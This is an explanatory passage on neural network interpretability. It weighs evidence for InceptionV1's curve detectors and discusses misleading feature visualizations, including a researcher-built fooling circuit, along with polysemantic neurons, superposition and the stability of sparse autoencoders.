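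The closest evidence on features comes from a study by Ukita (2018), which Leavitt and Morcos describe. Silencing neurons that were strongly selective for one orientation reduced accuracy more than silencing weakly selective ones. Curve detectors differ from one another in the orientation they detect, so this result is more relevant to them than any result about classes. But edge and line detectors are also selective for orientation, so a neuron with this selectivity is not necessarily a curve detector.

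Redundancy can also hide a neuron's role. Suppose a network recognises snow when the combined output of three snow neurons exceeds 4, and each outputs 3 for a snowy slope. Silencing any one of them leaves a total of 6, so the network still recognises snow, and each neuron would seem useless if tested alone. But the network no longer recognises snow when any two are silenced, because the total drops to 3.

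Real networks contain groups of neurons that respond to the same kind of object, such as the 15 dog neurons and six lamp neurons that Zhou and colleagues counted in 2014. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the 2018 finding when they silenced neurons one at a time, but silencing several at once suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. So if silencing a single neuron does no harm, that is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

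### Silencing the curve detectors

The obvious way to test whether curve detectors matter is to silence the ten in layer 3b of InceptionV1 and see what the network can no longer do. *Curve Detectors* lists editing circuits to ablate a neuron's behaviour among the project's techniques, and suggests that such edits could remove the unwanted perpendicular lines from traced curves. But it does not report how the network's accuracy changes without its curve detectors, and there seems to be no published figure for this. Fel and colleagues studied the curve family again in 2026, but their analysis of orientation concerned responses to drawn curves. It is therefore still an open question whether InceptionV1 needs its curve detectors to classify photographs.

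When the OpenAI group removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks from the dog-head circuit, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is a better test than a general loss of accuracy on dogs, because the circuit diagram predicts which photographs the network should misclassify, and removing a fur detector could not produce this pattern.

Curve detectors allow a similar prediction. The circle detectors in layer 4a take their main input from the ten curve detectors in 3b. If researchers silenced all ten, the circle detectors should respond much less to drawn circles. If they silenced only the arch detectors, the circle detectors should respond less to the top of a circle. Silencing all ten should also reduce the network's accuracy more on photographs of clocks, plates and wheels than on photographs of, for example, long-haired dogs. As a control, researchers could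 silence ten other neurons from the same branch with similar average activations.

The total loss of accuracy might still be small. Layer 3b also contains neurons that respond to curves in two orientations, and later layers could probably recover part of an outline from their line and boundary detectors. ImageNet classifiers can also recognise many objects by their texture. If accuracy hardly changed, the circle detectors' response would help distinguish these explanations. If they still worked, that would indicate that other neurons carry the same information about curves. If they failed, the network would have been using curves for little of what ImageNet tests.

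### Causal tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have moved from single neurons to small sets of connections and to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* tests how much of AlexNet each of its 1,000 output neurons needs. For each category, the method scores connections by how much they contribute to that category's output and removes those with the lowest scores. It then replaces that neuron's output in the full network with its output from the pruned network and checks whether the classification is still correct. For the median category, 5% of the connections were enough to keep 85% of the original accuracy on this test.

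This resembles Bau and colleagues' finding that 20 neurons out of 512 can be nearly enough to recognize one kind of scene. It makes reading a network look more manageable, since most connections seem to matter little to any one category. However, a small circuit may still be hard to understand, because the remaining 5% of connections could link neurons whose features nobody can name.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied what makes a learned feature fire in CLIP's vision transformer. Researchers usually inspect the image patches where a feature is most active, but every patch in a transformer can receive information from the whole image, so the cause may be in other patches. Han and colleagues used attribution to find the patches that drove each activation, then checked the result by inserting patches into images. The patches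 chosen by attribution restored or suppressed the feature more effectively than the patches where it was most active. One feature that might have seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. The experiment tests what causes a feature to fire, but not whether the network's output depends on that feature.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a network uses the features found in it. It examines a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained to tell types of aircraft apart. Blurring the parts of a photograph where selected features were active lowered the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random parts did, especially when the blur extended to the surrounding patches. But blurring an engine or tail affects every feature that responds to that region,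 so the result shows that the region matters without isolating the feature. Silencing the feature inside the network while leaving the photograph intact would separate the feature's effect from the region's. The study concludes that its features only partly align with the aircraft parts that people name, and that a single feature does not necessarily decide the answer.

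## Whether visualizations and top examples can mislead

Researchers usually look at a neuron's feature visualization and the photographs that excite it most before naming it. Both kinds of picture activate the neuron at the very top of its range, so they may not represent what it normally does. People may also see a pattern in the pictures that has little to do with the neuron.

### Predicting which photograph excites a neuron

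If a visualization tells people what a neuron detects, they should be able to predict how the neuron responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* with a forced-choice task. Participants saw reference images, either feature visualizations or ImageNet photographs, some of which excited a neuron in InceptionV1 very strongly and others very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the neuron more. One photograph came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

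Ten people were right 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this formula, participants knew the answer in 64% of the trials with visualizations and 84% with photographs.

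The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% and 91% with the same arrangement of images. With only one reference image, as in many publications, they scored 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. People did not score significantly better on neurons chosen because their visualizations looked interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, so published examples may be fairly representative in this respect.

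High accuracy on the task shows that people have learned what correlates with a neuron's activity, but they may still be wrong about the cause. This gives photographs an advantage. Suppose a neuron responds to fur and its top photographs all show dogs. A participant who wrongly concludes that it detects dogs will still pick the new photograph with a dog in it, and will usually be right.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

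Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends more on knowing what causes a neuron to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of the image. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the neuron's activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants chose the copy that they thought would excite the neuron more. For example, someone who knew that a neuron responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

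The last column of the table applies the same correction for guessing.

| Reference images | Accuracy | Answers known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 34% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% | 32–34% |

Simple rules that ignore the neuron did almost as well. Always choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the paid online participants.

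In this experiment, people who saw both visualizations and dataset examples did no better than people who saw only one. This matters because Olah and colleagues argue that the two complement each other, with visualizations showing cause and examples showing what happens in practice. But the test was demanding, because a square of fixed size can hide several features at once and the two copies of some photographs produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. It also varied between neurons, and was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

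Zimmermann and colleagues tested neurons from only two kinds of branch in InceptionV1, those with three-by-three filters and those with pooling. The curve detectors in layer 3b belong to the five-by-five branch, so the experiment did not include them.

### Networks altered to mislead

A visualization can also be entirely wrong about a neuron. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three more units combine these signals, with k set to a very large number:

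B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

In this example, k is 100. When a photograph activates the feather unit at F = 8 and the doughnut unit at D = 3, B is 0 and C is 8, so A outputs 8, the same as the feather unit. For a synthetic image with the same F and D, B is 3 and C is 0, so A outputs 3, the same as the doughnut unit. Someone who visualizes A will therefore see doughnuts, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as a photograph.

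Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to rearrange the visualizations of the whole last layer and, in another version, to produce a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Training is unlikely to produce such a circuit on its own, because it uses no synthetic images and does not reward recognising them. Visualizations usually excite a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does, so in a second method, Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until the neuron's activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In a ResNet-50, this made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy. This method is more relevant to ordinary networks, because their training also adjusts a neuron's behaviour on photographs, while its behaviour far above that range does not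 affect the training result.

### Visualizations in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether an unaltered InceptionV1 processes visualizations in the same way as photographs. They used the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. For each earlier layer, they measured how well the activations produced by a category's visualization correlated with those produced by its photographs, and compared this with correlations between photographs:

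similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the correlation between the visualization and photographs of its category, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same category, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different categories. If r_vis is 0.42, r_same is 0.6 and r_diff is 0.4, the similarity is 0.1. A visualization of a cat would score 1 if the network processed it like a photograph of a cat, and 0 if the network processed it like a photograph of an airplane.

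The similarity was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only after that. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is too strong because the correlation covers every neuron in a layer, while only a small number may matter to the category. A visualization with a dozen cat faces on a garish background could excite those few neurons as a cat photograph would, but excite hundreds of others differently. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments also used visualizations to make correct predictions, which they could not have done if visualizations had nothing to do with natural images.

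The check shows that a visualization can lead to the right output while producing an unusual pattern of activity in earlier layers. It didn't cover visualizations of neurons in the middle of the network, including the curve detectors. The curve detectors have only a few layers below them where such differences could arise.

### What a maximum leaves open

Better optimisation can't remove every doubt, because the highest and lowest points of a function say little about the rest of it. Consider an image with two pixels, x and y, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two neurons:

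f = 0.9x + 0.1y

g = 0.1x + 0.9y

Neurons f and g both give their maximum of 1 when the pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when they are black, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The visualizations don't show which neuron fires strongly for this image.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows which images produce a neuron's maximum and minimum values, what those values are, and that the function is a neural network. For any method of predicting the neuron's other values, there is some neuron that fits all this information but for which the method's prediction is off by at least half the neuron's range on some image. No method can therefore guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. The proof also covers several narrower classes of function, and reliable prediction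 becomes possible only with very strong restrictions.

This result is about guarantees and doesn't show that real neurons behave this way. A similar limit applies to any finite set of photographs or drawings if the function can take any values between them. Weights avoid this limit because they specify the function itself, although a reader still has to interpret them.

### Top examples that change with the dataset

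Photographs avoid the problem of unnatural stimuli, but the top examples depend on which collection the researcher searches. The clearest example comes from a language model studied in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The model represents each sentence as 768 numbers, each treated as a neuron. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

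They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, but they didn't reveal what the neuron encoded. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a city may share a style because they are in one district, but the northernmost houses in another city will look different. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the neuron's apparent meaning changes from one collection to another.

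Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some meanings that were more stable across datasets. For about 1.6% of the neuron-word pairs they examined, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, in all four datasets as the neuron's value increased. This would almost never happen by chance. They recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a single, sufficiently diverse dataset also reduces the risk of being misled, but acknowledges that a neuron's strongest examples might still come from only one part of it.

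The name given to a unit in a vision network can also stop fitting on a new dataset. The bus unit had no buses among the ImageNet photographs that activated it most, although the name of VGG-16's airplane unit still fit.

### Random directions and untrained networks

The random directions in BERT are a useful control because nobody had claimed that they meant anything. The result was different in AlexNet, a vision network, where random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer labelled concepts than individual neurons did. Individual neurons may therefore differ more from random directions in AlexNet than in BERT's last layer, although the BERT study relied on annotators' own descriptions and the AlexNet study on overlap with labelled pixels.

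An untrained network can serve as another control. Its weights are random, so any pattern in the photographs that most activate a neuron must come from the photographs, the network's design or the method of selection. Such patterns are quite likely, because similar photographs tend to produce similar activations even with random weights. For example, a neuron's top ten photographs might all show stripes even though it never learned to detect them. If people could describe the top photographs of untrained neurons as easily as those of trained ones, a clear theme would not be evidence of learning.

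Borowski et al. and Zimmermann et al. tested people only on a trained InceptionV1, so their experiments don't answer this question. The comparison with monkey neurons, which included an untrained AlexNet, partly answers it for responses to shapes. Some of the untrained network's units fitted the V4 model moderately well, but none fitted it as well as the best units of the trained network.

An untrained neuron could prefer curves of one orientation by chance. But ten untrained neurons would be very unlikely to all have smooth, evenly shaped tuning curves, take input from earlier curve neurons along matching arcs, and send their output to the right places on a circle detector.

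### The sentiment neuron

A name can describe a neuron accurately even if the neuron is less important than its discoverers thought. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit alone distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. The researchers concluded that this unit contained nearly everything the model had retained about sentiment.

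In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit and trained a new classifier on the remaining units. The table lists the new classifier's accuracy on two sets of film reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Short reviews (Stanford) | Full reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 91.8% |
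| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 91.5% |

On the short reviews, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone. This refutes the claim that one unit held nearly all the information. It doesn't show that the name "sentiment neuron" is wrong, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If 100 units were each right 57% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 92% of the time.

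Radford and colleagues also had causal evidence. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the model wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment, though the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest tested only classification, so their results don't undermine this evidence.

Their other experiment gives a better reason to question the name. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 92% to 52%. The model's final state evidently depends heavily on the last words of a review. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is more accurate than calling it a detector of positive reviews. The rest of the dispute is about how much the network depends on the neuron.

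### Visualizations closer to photographs

Recent methods try to produce images that excite a feature and also resemble natural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the aim should be a whole distribution of images instead of a single extreme one. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. Of all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to p has the form

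q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 2 and 1% have 4. With β = 1, the share of images with an activation of 2 rises to 32%, and the share with 4 rises to 26%. The new distribution favours images that excite the feature but still includes a range of activations, whereas a search for the top examples would return only the strongest.

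Zhou and colleagues approximate this distribution with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, also adjusts the image to increase the target's activation. They contrast it with two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which search for text prompts that lead an image generator to produce images that activate the target. Such prompts can miss visual details that are hard to put into words.

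EnergyDPS was tested on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, without knowing which method had produced the images. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, which optimises images directly.

A visualization can suggest a clear meaning that is wrong. The raters didn't have to predict how the feature would respond to new photographs, and the rating study didn't include top photographs, which had done better than visualizations in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. The diffusion model may also add plausible details that the feature doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

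### Which arguments for curve detectors survive

These objections affect the seven arguments in *Zoom In* very unevenly.

| Argument that the neurons detect curves | Effect of the objections |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization produces curves | Weakened, because it shows only extreme stimuli |
| Photographs that excite the neurons contain curves | Weakened, but less so because the sample covers the whole range of activation |
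| Drawn curves excite the neurons | Stands |
| Rotating a photograph passes the response to the next neuron | Stands, but doesn't identify the stimulus as a curve |
| The weights implement curve detection | Largely stands |
| Later neurons use the curves as expected | Weakened where the later neurons' names come from pictures |
| Hand-set weights reproduce the responses | Stands |

Drawn curves are the best answer to most of the objections because they come from outside ImageNet, the experimenter controls their content, and they produce weak responses as well as strong ones. A fooling circuit might process them as synthetic images, but it would have to be visible in the weights, and the largest weights into 3b:379 come from early curve and line detectors.

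The argument from weights still depends partly on visualizations, because the names of those earlier neurons are partly based on them. But only a few layers connect those neurons back to the first layer, so the argument is much safer than relying on a visualization alone.

The objections weaken the claim of purity more, because a second feature that activates the neurons but is rare in ImageNet could be missing from both the visualizations and the labelled photographs. They provide no new evidence that such a feature exists.

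### Deep neurons known only from pictures

For a deep neuron with no drawn stimuli and no traced circuit, only the first two arguments are available, and both are weakened. Participants in the forced-choice task did well across most layers, so pictures of deep neurons aren't necessarily less informative than pictures of early ones. But without drawn stimuli or a traced circuit, researchers lack the evidence that would reveal a mistake in interpreting those pictures.

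A name based on a neuron's top photographs is reasonable evidence that the neuron's activity correlates with the named feature within the dataset, but much weaker evidence that the feature causes the activity. In the occlusion task, visualizations and top photographs each raised the share of answers people knew only from 20% to about a third.

The evidence for the dog-head neuron is stronger because Olah and colleagues traced its circuit, but that circuit spans four layers whose neurons also need names. If the names in each layer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four layers were right would be only 66%. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. A deep neuron's label is therefore still unconfirmed if pictures are the only evidence for it.

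## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Some neurons have no single correct name. The best-known example in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues report that the neuron's visualizations contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a feature common to all of them. A response to pairs of round, shiny things could explain why the neuron fires for both eyes and headlights, but not why it fires for furry legs.

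A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The dog-head neuron responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, but these are two views of one thing, so it is multifaceted but not polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of multifaceted neurons to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and notes that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Whether two meanings are related is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron that responded only to cat faces and cat legs could be called a cat detector, but 4e:55 also responds to cars, which makes it clearly polysemantic.

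InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated them. Layer 4c has a clean car neuron, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. This is evidence against the explanation that a network mixes unrelated things, such as cats and cars, because it can't tell them apart at that depth. Olah and colleagues attribute the mixing to superposition, which frees neurons for other tasks. Later layers can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

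### Reading a car back from dog neurons

Suppose a car adds 0.5 to each of four dog neurons, n₁ to n₄. A neuron in the next layer can recover the car by applying the same weights and subtracting a threshold of 0.5:

car = max(0, 0.5n₁ + 0.5n₂ + 0.5n₃ + 0.5n₄ − 0.5)

| Image | Four dog neurons | Weighted sum | Car signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog that excites one neuron | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
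| Dog that excites two neurons | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog that excites all four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The threshold removes the false signal from a single dog neuron. But when two dog neurons fire together, the result is the same as for a car, and when all four fire, it is three times as strong.

This is a serious restriction, because one photograph of a dog may well excite several dog neurons. The network could avoid this by using dog neurons that seldom fire together, such as detectors for different breeds. Or another neuron that fires at 1 for every dog could inhibit the car neuron with a weight of −1.5, which would cancel the false signal in every row of the table. But this inhibition would also keep the car neuron from detecting a real car with a dog beside it. Olah and colleagues do not trace which of these methods, if either, InceptionV1 uses.

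Geometrically, the values of the four neurons in the example are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, with each neuron as one axis. The car feature is the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1 and is at 60 degrees to every axis. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.5, so a dog neuron at 1 produces a false signal of 0.5. If the network spread the car over 100 neurons with a weight of 0.1 each, the overlap with any one neuron would be only 0.1 and the angle about 84 degrees.

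A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with hundreds of neurons can therefore have many more directions than neurons that interfere only slightly with one another.

### When superposition pays

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests when training produces this arrangement. Its small networks compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to reconstruct it:

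h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by feature importance. In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

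Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by 0.31. Corners that are not neighbours overlap by −0.81. If one feature is active at 1, its neighbours receive a false signal of 0.31 and the other two receive a negative signal, which ReLU sets to zero. A bias of −0.31 reduces the neighbours to zero as well and leaves the true feature at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at 1, each falls to 0.19, and the bias and ReLU then reduce it to zero. The feature between them receives 0.62 and wrongly becomes active.

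The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in 8% of cases. This rises to 81% if each is absent half the time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that the active features must be far fewer than the neurons, and the neurons far fewer than the features. ReLU is also necessary. Without it, negative interference also harms the network, which never stores more features than it has dimensions.

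Curves are rare enough for superposition, since 3b:379 fires at only about a tenth of positions, yet they have neurons of their own. The reason may be their importance. In the toy networks, as features become rarer, the less important ones go into superposition first, and the most important keep their own dimensions for longer. Curves help to recognise many kinds of object, while a car detector matters to only a few of ImageNet's thousand categories. This explanation is plausible but untested in InceptionV1, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

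Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues showed that even when there are enough neurons for every feature, random starting weights can align several features with the same neuron early in training, and training then reinforces the overlap. The clean car neuron in 4c does not rule this out, because the next layer starts from its own random weights and could mix the features by chance. Under either explanation, single neurons are a poor unit for interpreting that part of the network. A larger network would remove the need for superposition, but it could still produce polysemantic neurons by accident.

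### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If the features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. Most now use sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who applied the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe its two steps. An encoder calculates how active each learned feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the layer's activity x:

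fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation, and wᵢ, cᵢ, b and dᵢ are all learned. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activation, so that only a few features are active for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two.

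In the example of the car among the dog neurons, a car gives each of the four neurons a value of 0.5. An autoencoder that has learned only the four neurons' own directions needs all four features at 0.5 to rebuild these values, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has also learned the car direction, it can rebuild them with one feature at 1, for a penalty of λ. Learning five directions for four neurons therefore lowers the penalty.

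The same arithmetic can lead the autoencoder to learn features that the network doesn't use. Suppose the network stores fur and snouts at right angles, and a dog usually activates both at 1. The penalty is 2λ for two separate features, but only 1.41λ for one feature halfway between them that represents "fur with a snout". The autoencoder may therefore learn the combined feature even if later layers use fur and snouts separately.

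The researcher also has to choose how many directions to learn; the set of learned directions is usually called a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. But 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, never fired in a sample of ten million pieces of text, so the size of a dictionary doesn't reliably show how many features a network has.

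### The missing curve detectors

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers of InceptionV1 in which the OpenAI group had classified the neurons.

| Layer | Sparsity weight λ | Directions per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 0.0000001 | 2 |
| conv2d1 | 0.000005 | 4 |
| conv2d2 | 0.000005 | 4 |
| 3a, three-by-three branch only | 0.0000035 | 8 |
| 3b, five-by-five branch only | 0.0000035 | 8 |

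The five-by-five branch of 3b has 96 neurons, so its autoencoder learned 768 directions. Gorton sampled activity at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong activity because most positions show background and produce little. Each autoencoder trained on five billion samples, including repeats. She interpreted features using feature visualization and photographs from ten equal bands of activation, to avoid relying only on the photographs that activated a feature most.

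Several neurons that had been hard to name contribute to features that are easier to describe. The OpenAI group could not categorise neuron 44 of conv2d1, but the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors. Neuron 376 of 3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

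Gorton repeated the tests with drawings of curves. Some features the autoencoder learned closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The match is modest evidence that the original neurons represent real features, because the autoencoder was given no labels or other information about curves. The features that fill the gaps support the idea that the layer also represents orientations for which it has no dedicated neuron.

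This could happen through simple addition. If two curve neurons prefer orientations of 0 and 60 degrees, and their responses fall off as the cosine of the angle from the preferred orientation, their summed output is 1.73 for a curve at 30 degrees, 1.5 at 0 or 60 degrees and 0.87 at −30 or 90 degrees. Subtracting a threshold of 1.4 and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.33, 0.1 and 0. The result is a curve detector for 30 degrees, although neither neuron prefers that orientation.

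An autoencoder can therefore fill a gap in the orientations whenever the neighbouring neurons overlap enough. Gorton's new features are good evidence that the layer's joint activity contains the missing orientations, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 treats each one as a separate feature. To establish the second claim, researchers would have to find neurons in 4a whose weights match the new directions, as the circle detectors' weights match the known curve neurons.

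Gorton's most striking example is 3b:359, a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. It contributed most strongly to three learned features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty, λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose.

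We would expect this if two separate curve features share the neuron. Suppose a left curve raises the activations of 3b:359 and one other neuron to 1. Describing this with a double curve feature and a feature for the other neuron incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single left curve feature incurs 1.41λ, so a stronger penalty favours the single feature. However, the penalty favours any direction that allows a sparser description. A more direct test would check whether later neurons excited by the left curve also respond to the right one.

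Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic measurement. She thinks the examples reflect a more general trend but does not try to defend that claim. The share of the 768 directions in 3b that a person could name is therefore unknown, as is the number of polysemantic neurons that split as neatly as 3b:359.

### Features spread across branches

Gorton had trained the autoencoders for 3a and 3b on single branches to save computation, assuming that each feature would be in the branch with the most suitable filter size. She later trained one on all of 3b and found that this assumption was often wrong. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch, and some features had almost none there. Curve detectors were overrepresented among the specialised features, which agrees with the earlier finding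 about curve neurons. In a preliminary test on 5b, far deeper in the network, most features were spread over several branches.

The features from the original autoencoders still validly describe activity in their branch, but an autoencoder that covers only one branch will miss features that extend over several. The percentages also need to be compared with the share an evenly spread feature would have. If they measure the length of a direction, a feature spread evenly over all 480 neurons of 3b would have about 45% of its length in the 96 neurons of the five-by-five branch (the square root of 96/480, because squared lengths add). A figure of 80% is well above that.

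Bozoukov extended the search to layers 4a to 4e, with autoencoders trained on whole layers. He used a different type, TopK, which has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the 32 most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero. He chose it partly because autoencoders with a penalty often have many features that never fire. His dictionaries had 16 directions per neuron.

In the five-by-five branch of 4b, Bozoukov found features for animals in particular poses or positions. 4c had a mix of these and more general animal features, while the features in 4d and 4e seemed specific to species. Colour features in 4d were mostly in the one-by-one branch. He also traced a circuit from features for animals facing left and right in 4b to a feature for animal faces in 4c, and from there to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in 4d.

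The face feature had about 40% of its length in the five-by-five branch of 4c. That branch has an eighth of the layer's neurons, so an even spread would give 35%, and the result is weak evidence of specialization. The animal-part features of 4d are stronger evidence, at 40% to 60%. Like Gorton, Bozoukov gives examples but no full classification. His autoencoders cover 4e, but he does not report what happened to 4e:55.

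### Different runs, different features

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features a network uses, training it again from different random starting weights should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two 131,000-feature autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that the learned features are a useful way to divide up a layer's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

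Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders. Gorton used a sparsity penalty and Bozoukov used TopK, but neither reports how many features recurred when the autoencoder was retrained with a different random seed. Gorton did find counterparts of the three features of 3b:359 under three different penalties, which is some evidence that these three are stable.

Critics also have to be careful about claims of improvement. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a change to training that makes separate runs agree more closely. It also cites a finding that an earlier method, the archetypal autoencoder, seemed stable only because its runs shared the same starting values.

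Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable feature had little effect. The unstable features were not just noise, because different runs recovered the same small region of activation space but divided it along different directions.

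Suppose a property occupies a plane, and an autoencoder describes it with four directions spaced 90 degrees apart. One run might place them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each direction would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest direction from the other run, so a strict comparison would find no shared features even though both runs found the same plane. This could easily happen with curves because their orientation varies continuously.

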